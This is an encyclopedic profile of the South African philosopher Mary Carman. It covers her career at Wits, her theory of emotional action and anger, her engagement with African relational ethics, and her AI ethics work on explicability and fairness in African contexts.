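# Mary Carman: philosopher of emotion and AI ethics at the University of the Witwatersrand

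## Education, academic posts and current role

Mary Carman is a Senior Lecturer in the philosophy department at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg, South Africa, and a Fellow of the university's MIND Institute, which studies intelligence in machines, humans and animals. She works mainly on the philosophy of emotion and action, asking how people can act rationally when they act out of fear, anger or hatred. Since 2020 she has also published on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly with the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman and the philosopher Uwe Peters.

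Her central topic is rational agency, the capacity to act for reasons and to guide one's actions by them, as someone does when leaving a party in time to catch the last train. Emotional actions are harder to classify. Philosophers have traditionally held that to act rationally is to act on beliefs and desires about some goal. In her 2016 blog post *Emotional Actions*, Carman points out that a person who runs from danger in a fright often hasn't formed any beliefs or desires about what to do. On the traditional view, that person isn't acting rationally, even if running is sensible. Carman thinks this view leaves out too much of what people now know about emotion. In her biographical note for *Three Cheers For Enhancement?*, a Wireless Philosophy teaching video on biomedical technology, she gives her main aim as a "robust conception of rational agency" that has room for emotions.

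An opaque model is an AI system too complex for people, including its developers, to follow fully. Employers use such systems to help choose job applicants, and hospitals use them to make medical predictions. If nobody can tell how a system reached its decision, a rejected applicant has little basis for contesting it. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that make an opaque model's outputs understandable to people. Most of these methods work after the fact. Peters and Carman (2023) describe them in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* as either examining the system's inner workings, such as the weights it attaches to different factors, or comparing many inputs with their outputs to infer which factors made the difference. An explanation can cover a single decision or the whole model's behaviour, and it may be a picture (a saliency map, which highlights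 the parts of an image that most affected the result), a set of scores or a piece of text. Peters and Carman also include under XAI those models that are simple enough for people to understand directly, such as a linear regression, which adds up weighted factors.

### Wits, London and Geneva

Carman holds an honours BA and an MA from Wits, according to the university's *Academic Staff* list of 3 December 2021. She then received a PhD from King's College London in 2015. Her supervisors were Maria Alvarez, who writes mainly on reasons and action, and Bill Brewer, who is known for his work on perception. Her thesis, "Feeling Reasons: How emotions explain action", defends a rational role for emotion in action, and she traces her main research aim back to the thesis.

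From 2015 to 2016 she was at Wits again, as a postdoctoral researcher. There she began working on bioethics, which later led her to AI. She also wrote on African philosophy, and in 2016 the *South African Journal of Philosophy* published her defence of Kwasi Wiredu's project of "conceptual decolonisation". Wiredu, a Ghanaian philosopher, urged African philosophers to examine the concepts they had taken over from colonial languages and keep only those that stood up to scrutiny. People were then calling for South African universities to decolonise their teaching and research, and Carman offered Wiredu's project as a more moderate course than the complete subversion or destruction of colonial concepts.

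In April 2016 she moved to Switzerland as a postdoctoral research fellow with Thumos, the Genevan Research Group on Emotions, Values and Norms, where she stayed until 2017. The group, which is part of the Swiss Centre for Affective Sciences at the University of Geneva, suited her thesis topic.

She returned to Wits in 2018 and has worked there since. That year she published two articles on emotions and reasons for action, one in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* and one in *Philosophia*.

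### Promotion, and a grant on anger

Carman was promoted from Lecturer to Senior Lecturer, one rank below associate professor in the South African system, between December 2021 and May 2024. The promotion doesn't seem to have been announced, so these dates come from records of her title. The December 2021 staff list has her as one of four lecturers in a philosophy department of nine teaching staff, none of them senior lecturers. By May 2024, her author profile at The Conversation, a news site for which academics write, listed her as Senior Lecturer. She still had that title when she gave a talk at the University of Johannesburg on 30 July 2025, and the MIND Institute also lists her under it.

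While she was a lecturer, Carman won a three-year grant, for 2020 to 2022, from the National Research Foundation, South Africa's main public funder of research. The grant was part of the foundation's Thuthuka programme for early-career researchers and funded her project "Working with anger: A step towards a philosophy of emotion for Africa".

The title combines two interests that she had mostly pursued separately until then, and her publications from those years closely match it. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their work, lists a 2020 article on how frustration turns into moral anger, with South African student protests as its main example. In 2022 she published two more articles. In one she examines the complaint that angry people can't think clearly, and in the other she asks how much anger an African ethics of social harmony can allow. That year she also reviewed Myisha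 Cherry's *The Case for Rage*, a defence of anger in the struggle against racism. She published another article on anger and harmony in 2024, after the grant had ended.

### Into applied ethics and AI

Her first paper on AI also appeared in 2020, the year the anger project began. According to the short biography she uses at the MIND Institute, her work on the social and political side of emotion "has led indirectly" to AI ethics. She explains the link more fully in an earlier note for Wireless Philosophy, where she describes using her theoretical work on emotion in applied debates, including bioethics, and then drawing on some of that applied work when she began to collaborate on AI.

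Carman could draw on her work in bioethics. In 2019 she disputed the philosopher Steve Clarke's view of health workers who refuse on grounds of conscience to provide a treatment. Clarke had distinguished two bases for such refusals, a person's all-things-considered moral judgment and the dictates of conscience, and had given each a role in justifying them. Carman accepted the distinction but denied that both could justify a refusal, and argued mainly against using the dictates of conscience as a justification. A 2021 paper, closer to her work on emotion, discusses moral enhancement, the use of biomedical means to make people behave better. It focuses on Thomas Douglas's proposal to act directly on emotions that interfere with moral conduct. Carman grants for the sake of argument that moral enhancement is permissible, but objects that reducing an emotion leaves untouched the parts of a person's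 psychology that produced it.

The dates roughly support her account, since her work on bioethics dates from 2015–2016 and her work on AI from 2020. It probably also helped that Rosman worked at the same university. He is a professor in the School of Computer Science and Applied Mathematics at Wits, where he runs a robotics and machine learning laboratory. His research is mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. According to Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman*, he took two honours degrees at Wits and a PhD in informatics at Edinburgh in 2014. He is also a founder of the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine-learning summer school with satellite events in 47 African countries, and chief science officer of Lelapa AI, a company that builds AI for African users. He and Carman co-wrote the 2020 paper on whether a common principle of AI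 ethics should apply to research in Africa.

Carman's first paper with Peters came later, in 2023, when he held posts at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and the Center for Science and Thought in Bonn. In that paper and a companion piece on cultural bias, they reviewed studies that test explainable AI on human users.

Carman has also contributed to two papers on AI that works with maps, satellite images and other data about places. One, published in the journal *Patterns* in 2021, is about fairness and accountability when governments or aid organisations use AI to predict a disaster's effects, plan for it and work out who needs how much help afterwards. The other, published in *Big Data & Society* in 2022, is about Digital Earth, the effort to model and simulate the real world from large amounts of geographical data. It argues that the field has been too optimistic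 about technology and has not yet confronted high-risk AI systems or the unequal power between those who hold the data and the people it describes.

### The MIND Institute

Wits launched its Machine Intelligence and Neural Discovery Institute, or MIND, in November 2024, with Rosman as founding director. In the university's launch announcement, *Unlocking intelligence*, he distinguishes MIND, which is meant to work on the basic science of AI, from institutes that mostly build applications. MIND is meant to study machine, human and animal intelligence together, in the hope that natural intelligence will suggest how to build more efficient machines. The university also announced joint research with IBM and plans for large AI models in areas such as drug discovery, mining and astronomy, and it intends to appoint research chairs in AI across its five faculties. It wants philosophers, ethicists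 and policy specialists at the institute to consider how AI could embody African values, a question close to the one Carman and Rosman had taken up four years earlier.

Carman belongs to the first group of Fellows, 34 people the institute selected from across the university. They keep their posts in their own departments and meet for workshops, seminars and talks. Rosman compares this to putting a lot of "really smart people" in a box and shaking it. Wits University's *MIND Fellows* lists computer scientists, a palaeontologist who uses CT scans to study the origins of complex behaviour, a lung specialist, a scholar of media and politics, and the university's own legal adviser on research.

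Her entry there describes her as a specialist in the philosophy of mind and action who is interested in how emotion features in human rationality and intelligence, with AI ethics as a second line of research. That order fits an institute whose subject includes human intelligence. She also seems to serve as an ethicist there. In Mackay's *Where we MIND humans as much as code*, a 2025 article about the institute in the university's research magazine *Curiosity*, Carman spoke mostly in that role, about robots that care for people and about getting scientists to listen to philosophers.

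### Editing, and a talk on chatbots and friends

Outside Wits, Carman is one of two book review editors of *Philosophical Psychology*, a journal that connects philosophy with the psychological sciences. The other is Lauren Saling of RMIT University in Australia. The publisher's *About this journal* page lists both editors alongside citation figures for 2023, so Carman has probably held the position since 2024 at the latest. She knew people around the journal before then. Lisa Bortolotti of the University of Birmingham, who is listed first on its editorial board, also writes for Imperfect Cognitions, the blog on which Carman summarised her thesis in 2016. In 2025 the journal published Carman's introduction to two book symposia, in which several philosophers discuss a new book and its author usually replies. One of the books was Elizabeth Barnes's *Health Problems*, on what health is.

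Her talk in Johannesburg in July 2025 combined her two fields more closely than most of her published work does. She gave it with Katherine Furman, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool who works on health policy where people distrust the authorities, as part of a series on democracy in the age of AI. *ChatGPT me like a friend* (Furman and Carman, 2025) is about what they call lay consultation. People learn a lot by talking to relatives, friends or a stranger on the bus, and they rely on this even for serious decisions, such as how to vote or which doctor to trust. Sometimes they take it more seriously than what an expert tells them. Furman and Carman don't think this is foolish, because a conversation with a friend tends to be less emotionally charged than one with an expert, and a friend can offer things an expert may not, such as experience of the same trouble or advice that fits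 one's own values.

AI could disrupt this in two ways. A person may feel at ease with a chatbot and sense that it shares their values when neither feeling is warranted. Or the exchange may become emotionally charged and impair the person's judgment. Both worries are about feeling as much as false information, since lay consultation among friends depends on ease and trust. Furman and Carman's abstract leaves open whether the habit can still serve people well when some of the conversations are with machines, and they planned to take up that question in the talk.

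## How emotions can guide rational action

Carman asks whether someone who flees in fright, without first working out what to do, can be acting for a reason. She uses an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, in which a hiker running from a bear notices a crack in the rocks that is too narrow for the bear and climbs through. The hiker hasn't compared the crack with other hiding places, though she would probably have chosen the same one if she'd had time to think. She may not have chosen to start running, but her flight differs from a reflex such as a sneeze because she controls where she runs and has some awareness of what she is doing and why.

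A defender of the traditional view could reply that the hiker does act on a belief and a desire, just very fast, because she wants to live and believes the bear won't fit. Carman thinks this misdescribes fear. Emotions have intentional content, which means they are about something and present it in a certain way, as fear presents the bear as dangerous. Beliefs have content too, but Carman rejects the view, once held by philosophers, that an emotion is a bundle of beliefs and desires. That alone doesn't defeat the traditional view, since the hiker might have the beliefs and desires alongside her fear, and they might make her action rational. Carman needs to show that the fear could make it rational without them.

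### From caring to reasons

Carman tries to show how emotions can guide rational action in "Emotionally guiding our actions" (2018), and her 2016 blog post outlines the argument. She keeps one part of the traditional view, that a rational agent must control her actions and respond to reasons *as reasons*. A thermostat responds to the cold, but it doesn't treat the cold as a reason for anything. So the hiker must be aware of the danger when she acts, be aware of it as counting in favour of what she does, and be able to offer it as a reason that makes sense of her action. Her fear makes her aware of the danger, but the second condition is the difficult one.

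Carman's argument depends on caring. People respond emotionally to what seems to matter to them, and what matters to them depends on what they care about. A hiker who meets a bear is frightened because she cares about her life. The same could be true of a deer, but a person can also identify with what she cares about, and Carman holds that by default she experiences her fear as part of that caring. She therefore takes the apparent danger seriously, without having to judge that the bear is dangerous, as she would if she believed it. According to Carman, this is enough for the danger to strike her as favouring an action that protects what she cares about.

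In the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, Carman calls this consideration a pro tanto reason, which counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed by other reasons. A hiker whose child is still on the path has the same reason to climb into the crack, but a much stronger reason to turn back.

A lot depends on the words "by default", because people have emotions they disown, such as terror of a spider they know to be harmless. Carman recognises this problem and says she addresses it in the 2018 paper. In *Disruptive Emotions and Affective Injustice Within an African-Inspired Relational Ethics*, Carman (2024) refers back to that paper when she mentions people who discover an implicit bias in themselves and don't identify with it. Even if she can handle these cases, her account is about the reasons people *take* themselves to have. A man who leaps away from a harmless spider may be guiding his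 leap by a danger that isn't there. So if the account works, it shows that emotional action can be an exercise of rational agency, but not whether a particular fright was warranted.

### Does the discomfort of fear give a reason?

On this account, the danger is the hiker's reason to act, and her feeling of fear seems only to motivate her. In *Emotions and Reasons*, Patricia Greenspan gives emotion its own role in justifying action. She analyses an emotion as an evaluation that feelings of comfort or discomfort keep in mind. Fear is unpleasant, and on her view that unpleasantness is a further reason to act.

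Greenspan explains the idea by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Suppose a man is putting off a medical test. The test would do him 8 units of good, but its unpleasantness counts as 10 units of harm, so taking it would leave him 2 units worse off. If he also dreads the illness, and taking the test would rid him of 3 units of dread, he would end up 1 unit better off, and it makes sense to take it.

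In "How Emotions do not Provide Reasons to Act" (2018), Carman rejects Greenspan's account of how emotions give reasons. According to her abstract on PhilPeople, the account's central claim is that the discomfort matters as a fact about the agent's state of mind. This can go wrong in the case of the man with the medical test. If a stiff drink would also remove his 3 units of dread, with a downside of 1 unit, drinking would leave him 2 units better off and taking the test only 1. His discomfort was supposed to reinforce his reason to get tested, but it now favours drinking instead.

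Greenspan could reply that his discomfort is about the illness, so only doing something about the illness properly answers it. That seems right as a description of dread, but then the illness provides most of the justification. Carman's denial also has to be fairly narrow to be plausible. Discomfort surely gives people some reason to get rid of it, or nobody would have a reason to take an aspirin. But the hiker doesn't seem to climb into the rocks for that reason.

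### Whether the three papers fit together

In both 2018 papers, an emotional action is justified by what the emotion is about rather than by the agent's own discomfort. "Intentional Feelings, Practical Agency, and Normative Commitments" (2023) is harder to place alongside them, because in its abstract Carman questions the usual way of connecting emotion with action. Philosophers have mostly supposed that emotions matter to action because they track reasons, somewhat as a smoke alarm tracks smoke. Carman objects that this neglects what emotions feel like. Many philosophers now think that emotional feelings are themselves directed at things, so that the hiker's dread is a dread *of the bear* and not just a sensation that accompanies a thought about it. If so, Carman argues, the tracking view is at best incomplete and may be more deeply mistaken.

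This complicates her earlier work somewhat. In the paper on Greenspan, she began by asking what role is left for feeling if an emotion gives reasons through its content. If the feeling already has content, the two are harder to separate. Her account of the hiker also looks at first like a tracking view, in which fear detects danger.

The mild version of her 2023 criticism, however, is easy to reconcile with her 2018 view. Carman always required the hiker to identify with what she cared about as well as detect danger, and in 2016 she was already describing people as "committed" to how things appear to them emotionally. On this reading, the "normative commitments" in the 2023 title develop the part of her earlier theory that did not concern tracking. The strong version, on which the tracking view is fundamentally mistaken, would be much harder to reconcile with her work on anger, which relies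 on the idea that anger can represent an injustice correctly. Pál-Wallin's doctoral thesis, *Affective Engagement* (2025), shows what accepting the strong version would involve. Pál-Wallin also connects emotions with cares and commitments, but denies that emotions represent anything, and so has to explain in some other way what makes an emotion fitting. Carman is probably better off with the mild version.

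Hatred is a harder test than fear for any view of this kind. Philosophers have mostly asked whether hatred can be justified, for instance as a fitting response to someone's conduct. In "Hateful Actions and Rational Agency" (2022), Carman turns to what people do out of hatred. Her abstract cites psychologists who think hatred characteristically aims to destroy its target, not just hurt it. The caring account allows a person to guide such an action by reasons she takes herself to have. She may care intensely about her own group, see an outsider as a threat to it, and plan accordingly. This result seems acceptable, and even useful, because people who act from hatred are often methodical and we hold them responsible. But it means that calling an action "rational" in Carman's sense does not amount to praising it.

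### Frustration, and the complaint that angry people can't think

In "Moving between frustration and anger" (2020), Carman's main example is the Fees Must Fall student protests against the cost of university education, which began in October 2015 at Wits, where she works. According to African Arguments, a site that covers African politics, the Rhodes Must Fall campaign to decolonise the University of Cape Town had foreshadowed them. Carman notes on PhilPeople that frustration is central to much political anger, yet philosophers had paid it little attention.

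The difference matters because the two emotions call for different responses from other people. A student who can't register because she owes fees is frustrated, since something is keeping her from a goal she cares about. A burst pipe that closed the registration office would frustrate her too. Moral anger also requires seeing someone's action as wrong or an arrangement as unjust. Once she sees the fees themselves as an injustice, she is making an accusation, and others can ask whether it's true. They can also try to avoid that question by treating her anger as mere frustration, as if she only needed a payment plan.

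Critics of anger have two main complaints, and Amia Srinivasan sets out both in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018). Martha Nussbaum and Glen Pettigrove argue that anger backfires even when people have suffered political injustice, because it alienates possible allies and aggravates conflict. Pettigrove adds that it corrupts a person's thinking. Carman knew the first complaint from reviewing Nussbaum's *Anger and Forgiveness* in 2016. Her 2022 paper, "Unpacking a Charge of Emotional Irrationality", is about the second.

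That complaint, if true, would be a serious problem for Carman, who holds that anger can help people come to know and understand what they are angry about. A student angry about fees may go and read the university's budget. But if anger also damages the student's ability to reason about what she finds there, it undermines the inquiry it started. According to Carman, people who call an angry person irrational often assume something like this without saying so. Once the assumption is explicit, one can check whether the person has failed to weigh the evidence or has weighed it and reached a conclusion her critic dislikes. Some angry people do reason badly on a given occasion, but a critic can't establish this by pointing only to their anger.

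Telling someone to calm down can also be a wrong in itself. Anger is apt when the injustice it represents is real, and Carman holds that apt anger has value as a correct view of the situation, whether or not it achieves anything. Someone who tells the victim of an injustice to moderate apt anger because it is unproductive or looks irrational may be committing what philosophers call affective injustice, a wrong done to people in their emotional lives. Carman adopts Francisco Gallegos's general definition, on which people suffer affective injustice when they are wrongly deprived of "affective goods" they are owed, such as having emotions that fit their situation. The term is modelled on "epistemic injustice", an example of which is refusing to believe a witness because of her accent. Gallegos points out that the comparison is difficult because philosophers roughly agree on what it is to do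 well as a knower, but not as a being with emotions.

### Anger in an ethic of harmony

African relational ethics is a family of moral theories from African traditions in which harmonious or communal relationships have central value. Anger is almost by definition a problem for these theories. Desmond Tutu, the former Archbishop of Cape Town, wrote that harmony, friendliness and community are prized in the ethic of ubuntu (roughly, humanness), and that people should avoid whatever subverts them "like the plague". He listed anger and resentment among what corrodes them.

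Carman thinks this unfairly forces victims of apartheid or colonial rule to choose between being aptly angry and acting morally. One reply is that anger sometimes serves harmony in the long run. Colin Chasi has made a similar case for violence, with Shaka Zulu and Nelson Mandela among his examples, and Carman finds it convincing as far as it goes. But this kind of argument permits disruption only as a means to harmony. If apt anger has value of its own, a theory that counts only harmony leaves that value out. Praise of harmony can also serve those in power. Chasi quotes Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, who complained that Africans were forever being told how peace-loving they were, with the implication that revolution would go against their nature.

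Carman first attempted a solution in a response to the philosopher Bernard Matolino. In *Emotion as a Feature of Aristotelian Eudaimonia and African Communitarianism* (2015), Matolino compares African communitarian ethics with Aristotle's argument that the human good is to exercise reason well, because reason is what distinguishes human beings. Matolino holds that African communitarianism is grounded in emotion, so long as the emotion is aligned with reason. In *Circumscribing the space for disruptive emotions within an African communitarian framework* (2022), Carman asks which emotions such an ethics can include, and whether anger and resentment can be among them.

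She looks for an answer in P. F. Strawson's idea of reactive attitudes, which are responses such as resentment and gratitude to the good or ill will that others show in their behaviour. To resent someone is to treat him as answerable for what he did, which is a way of staying in a relationship with him. Such anger disrupts the peace, but it is also a way of taking the other person seriously as a member of the community.

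### Metz's theory, and Carman's change of mind

*A Relational Moral Theory* (2022), by the University of Pretoria philosopher Thaddeus Metz, seemed to accommodate this idea better. Tutu, as Metz reads him, wants people to bring about as much harmony as possible, whereas Metz wants them to respect each individual's *capacity* for harmonious relationships. He calls such relationships friendly. They combine identity, which means thinking of oneself as part of a "we" and joining in shared projects, with solidarity, which means acting for other people's good out of sympathy for them.

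The shift from harmony to the capacity for harmony makes a practical difference. Metz describes a peacekeeper who shoots attackers to stop them from killing a woman because of her ethnicity. Shooting them is extremely unfriendly, but they have badly misused their own capacity for friendliness, and respect for that capacity can permit force against them.

In *Harmony, Disruption, and Affective Injustice*, Carman (2023) extended the point from force to feeling. Philosophers usually understand Strawson's reactive attitudes as responses to how people use their rational capacities. Carman suggested that within Metz's theory they respond to how people use their capacity for harmonious relationships. On this view, someone who is angry at a neighbour for cheating the community treats him as a person who could have acted as a friend and didn't. This would also give African relational ethics an affective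 good of its own, the freedom to respond to how others use that capacity. The theory could then explain what victims lose when someone tells them to be quiet.

Metz (2025), in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, replied that Carman was "dead right" about anger as a form of respect, but he argued that attitudes and emotions belong to virtue. His book is about right action, which requires only that one treat people as mattering for their own sake. He argued that a peacekeeper who shoots without anger does nothing wrong, while one who shoots partly out of anger shows no bad character and may even be the better person. Metz also accepted Carman's answer to the worry that structural injustice often has no individual culprit to be angry with. She had proposed treating institutions as something like agents, since people choose the principles on which institutions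 act.

This reply is generous, but it leaves out part of what Carman wanted. If anger is a matter of virtue, Metz can explain why an angry victim isn't a bad person. But telling her to calm down is an action, and a theory of right action should settle whether it's wrong. Metz could probably argue that it is, because silencing someone is unfriendly, but he doesn't discuss this.

Carman had abandoned the argument Metz was agreeing with by the time his reply came out. In her 2024 article, she contends that Metz's theory has room for anger only because it ranks the individual's capacity above actual harmony, and that this ranking makes it doubtful as a communitarian theory. Other critics, including Anthony Oyowe and Lucy Allais, had already made similar objections to Metz.

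Carman also questions whether the capacity is really relational. Metz counts a property as relational if it makes essential reference to something beyond the individual. Carman replies that a person might exercise the capacity alone, by relating to herself in a friendly way. Her example is Beatriz Flamini, who set out to spend five hundred days in a cave without seeing or speaking to anyone and reported that her conversations with herself were growing friendlier. She adds that if a capacity is relational merely because describing it requires mentioning other people, the capacity for language is relational too, and the distinction between relational and non-relational properties is of little use.

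Flamini is a shaky example because she had already spent a lifetime around other people and was recording messages for researchers. Metz may have unintentionally helped Carman's case in the same 2025 reply by suggesting, in answer to a different critic, that people might have a duty to treat *themselves* in friendly ways. If they can do that, the capacity doesn't always need a second person.

Her other argument is simpler and stronger, and doesn't depend on what counts as a relational property. Carman argues that communitarians place the highest value on harmonious community, while Metz places it on the individuals who are capable of such community, as Allais puts the distinction. Metz had told Oyowe in 2014 that he was only identifying what is morally valuable about a person, not claiming that anyone could live without a community. Carman can accept this, because Metz still ranks individuals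 above community. Metz has a partial answer, since he never set out to reproduce a whole tradition. By "African" he means what is salient in African thought, and he thinks every tradition has gaps that others can fill. That may defend his theory in its own right, but it doesn't give Carman the way she wanted to make room for anger while keeping harmony first.

Carman thinks it would be too easy to reject harmony for this reason. Communitarian philosophers have been trying to recover and develop the values of people whom colonial rule oppressed, and it would be odd to overrule them in the name of affective injustice, a concept meant to help the oppressed. That concept also faces a real difficulty, because if morality requires people to pursue harmony for its own sake, asking someone to give up her anger may not wrong her.

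Carman leaves several possibilities open. Philosophers might treat harmony as a virtue to cultivate, as Allais suggests in reading Tutu, or rework Matolino's idea of communitarian emotions. Carman now doubts her own 2022 proposal for reworking that idea, because reactive attitudes belong to individuals, much as Metz's capacity does. Philosophers might also revise the concept of affective injustice so that it doesn't presuppose liberal values. For this she recommends African feminist philosophers, including Nompumelelo Zinhle Manzini, who has criticised one influential communitarian account of personhood as gendered, ableist and anti-queer.

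## Whose values should guide AI in Africa

In her work on AI, Carman uses communitarian values to test ethical principles written outside Africa. Most guidelines for AI come from organisations in Europe and North America, and discussions of AI ethics in Africa usually start from them. In 2020 Carman and Rosman asked whether researchers in Africa should adopt one widely endorsed guideline, the principle of explicability, which requires that AI decisions be intelligible and that someone be accountable for them.

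Carman says that bioethics and the politics of emotion led her to AI, and the link with bioethics is easier to see. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) built a European framework for AI on the four standard principles of medical ethics (do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and be just) and added a fifth, explicability. Bioethicists had already argued about whether the autonomy principle suits African patients and research volunteers, so anyone who knew their work could expect the same argument about AI.

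Carman's own bioethics papers, on conscientious refusal and moral enhancement, resemble the AI work more in method than in subject. In each, she grants part of another philosopher's proposal and asks whether the rest follows.

### Testing borrowed ideas

Her 2016 defence of Kwasi Wiredu is closer to the question about AI, because Wiredu asked what Africans should do with ideas that came with colonial rule. Shabane (2021), in *Conversational Thinking as a Method of Conceptual Decolonization*, retells an example from Carman's paper. A teacher introduces neutrons by giving pupils a word and a description, and the pupils can then think and talk about neutrons. People learn many of their concepts this way, so a child who goes to school in a colonial language takes on the concepts that come with it, often without examining them.

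Wiredu's remedy was to restate a philosophical problem in one's own language and see whether it still made sense. He tried this on Descartes, who treated certainty as the impossibility of error. In Akan, a language of Ghana, "I am certain" translates roughly as "I see very clearly", and Wiredu thought an Akan speaker would be unlikely to confuse being certain with being infallible. But he didn't reject Descartes's idea merely because it sounds odd in Akan, since the problem might be with Akan. He thought philosophers had to settle such questions on "independent grounds", with arguments that speakers of both languages could follow.

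Critics have attacked both the method and the claim that it decolonises anything. In *A defence of Wiredu's project of conceptual decolonisation*, Carman (2016) replies that the critics overlook the theory behind Wiredu's wider work. She and Rosman seem to treat explicability much as Wiredu treated Descartes. They neither reject the principle for being European nor accept it just because so many organisations have.

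### Why explicability passes the test

Floridi and colleagues describe explicability as a combination of intelligibility, which means people can answer "how does it work?", and accountability, which means they can answer "who is responsible for the way it works?"

According to the PhilPeople abstract of "Applying a principle of explicability to AI research in Africa: should we do it?", Carman and Rosman argue that developers shouldn't assume a principle holds everywhere, because values vary across cultures. Developers have particular reason to be careful in Africa, where outsiders have a history of imposing their values. Carman and Rosman conclude that AI research there should adopt the principle of explicability because it can help people develop AI with African interests and values in mind and can help researchers with some of the computational problems in machine learning.

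Carman and Rosman explained their worry about borrowed principles to general readers in a 2021 article for The Conversation, which Wits republished as *Should we trust machines?* Their example is autonomy, which the AI4People framework explains as people's right to make decisions for themselves. They note that critics in bioethics think this principle fails to do justice to the communitarian values common across Africa. The principle may even need exceptions before an intervention can work.

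In *Fairness and accountability of AI in disaster risk management*, Gevaert, Carman, Rosman and two co-authors (2021) cite research showing that many women in developing countries prefer to involve their partners when deciding whether to join a study on reproductive health. International research ethics permits this, but as an exception to the rule that individuals decide for themselves. Gevaert and colleagues object that this treats individual decision-making as normal and other ways of deciding as deviations.

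A defender of autonomy could reply that a woman who chooses to consult her partner is exercising her autonomy. That seems right, so this example doesn't show that autonomy is a foreign value. A harder case is a woman who wants to decide alone in a community that expects her not to. Here the values conflict, and Carman and Rosman's article gives no way of choosing between them. In *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022) cite the 2020 paper to support their own doubts about autonomy, but they also suggest a middle way. They borrow an idea of autonomy from African accounts of personhood, in which the community helps a person to choose freely and carry out her own plan of life. This is attractive, but it works only if the community will help with a plan it dislikes.

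Doubts about importing autonomy also apply to explicability, because Floridi and colleagues want AI to be explicable partly because they value autonomy. In their view, people can't decide sensibly what to hand over to a machine unless they know how it would act in their place. Carman and Rosman therefore need a case for explicability that someone could accept without first accepting individual autonomy, which is roughly what Wiredu meant by independent grounds. Accountability probably provides one, since a village council that decides collectively has as much reason as any individual to ask who is responsible for a faulty flood warning.

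### People without phones

Carman and Rosman's practical argument rests on learning systems needing data, which people can choose and label well only if they know something about the problem. For example, analysts have used mobile phone records to estimate how many people are in an area before and after a disaster, but the records miss many vulnerable people because they are less likely to have phones.

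Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 residents each, but 900 people own phones in the richer one and only 300 in the poorer one. An analyst who knows that 60 per cent of all the residents own a phone estimates each neighbourhood's population by dividing its number of phone owners by 0.6, which gives 1,500 people in the richer neighbourhood and 500 in the poorer one. The total of 2,000 is correct, so checking it would not reveal the error. But a relief agency that shared out food by these estimates would send three-quarters of it to the richer neighbourhood instead of half.

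This supports Carman and Rosman's view that ethical and technical failures often go together, since the estimate is unfair because it's inaccurate. They give a similar example from computer vision: a system that identifies buildings will probably do badly where people build with different materials. Neither example supports the case for explicability as strongly. An explanation of the population model would show that it relied on phone records, which the analyst already knew. To find the mistake, someone also has to know who owns a phone, and local people are more likely to know that than a developer in another country.

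Gevaert and colleagues, who also use the phone example, recommend that algorithm designers draw on that sort of knowledge by working with members of affected communities and academics who know the area. Together they should identify which design choices build in values, decide which groups to check for bias, and work out how to communicate a model's uncertainty. Governments could arrange the meetings and represent communities in international discussions. Many of these choices may still be open, since most working disaster warning systems had not yet fully integrated AI, according to *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (2025).

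Gevaert and colleagues also want designers to treat local people both as sources of information and as "valuers" with their own view of what matters. They retell a story about relief workers during a famine in Uganda who gave food first to women and children, as the most vulnerable, and later found that people were passing it on to the elderly, in line with a local respect for social order. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that a programme can fail if it ignores local values, and that outsiders may end up imposing their own.

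But a relief worker could fully understand the custom and still think that a starving child should eat first. Wiredu would have allowed for this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kwasi Wiredu*, he wanted African thinkers to root out the unsavoury parts of their own traditions as well as unnecessary Western ideas. An aid agency can find out what people value by consulting them, but it still has to decide what to do when it thinks they are wrong or when they disagree with one another.

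In *AI ethics and data governance in the geospatial domain of Digital Earth* (2022), Carman and a different group of co-authors acknowledge the problem of disagreement. They recommend that anyone building large digital models of the planet involve local communities and pay attention to conflicts within them. For instance, someone mapping an informal settlement from drone images could ask residents which objects they'd rather keep private, then blur those. But the residents may disagree, and some will have more power than others.

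The co-authors also want researchers to collect cases of AI principles in use, because published guidelines seldom explain how to apply them. The International Society for Digital Earth's *WG3- Digital Earth Governance and Ethics* lists Carman as co-chair of that working group, with Caroline Gevaert and Marina Micheli. After the paper, the group publicly called for such cases.

### Does AI need to explain itself?

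Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that explicability is a bad principle in general. If he is right, there isn't much point in asking whether it suits Africa. He wrote before Carman and Rosman, but his objections apply to the principle they defend.

Robbins argues that whether a decision needs explaining depends on what is decided, not on who or what decides it. When his daughter hits her brother he wants to know why, but he doesn't demand a justification when she starts dancing. Likewise, a bank should explain why it refused a loan whether a person or a machine made the decision. He adds that many uses of AI carry little risk. One system detects signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls, and by the figures he cites it is 93 per cent accurate, against 73 per cent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He thinks it would be a mistake to abandon the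 system just because its decisions can't be explained.

These are good objections to a rule that *all* AI must be explicable, but Carman and Rosman could accept both and keep most of their argument. Floridi and colleagues ask for explanations mainly of "socially significant decisions", and Carman and Rosman treat the principle as a source of specific recommendations.

The "catch" in Robbins's title is more serious. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant, and the explanation it produces is the neighbourhood she lives in. This is useful only if someone at the bank can tell whether that is an acceptable reason. But if the bank already knows which reasons are acceptable, such as high debt relative to savings, it could write them into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

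This seems too quick. People can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones or say how much each should count. A loan officer may be sure that an applicant's height is irrelevant and still not know how to weigh a market trader's irregular income against her record of repaying relatives. The acceptable reasons also vary from place to place. Effoduh, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, points out that where people mostly pay in cash, a credit-scoring tool's explanations may be irrelevant or incomprehensible to them. A bank can't simply import the list of good reasons along with the software, which fits Carman and Rosman's view that people have to check imported standards locally.

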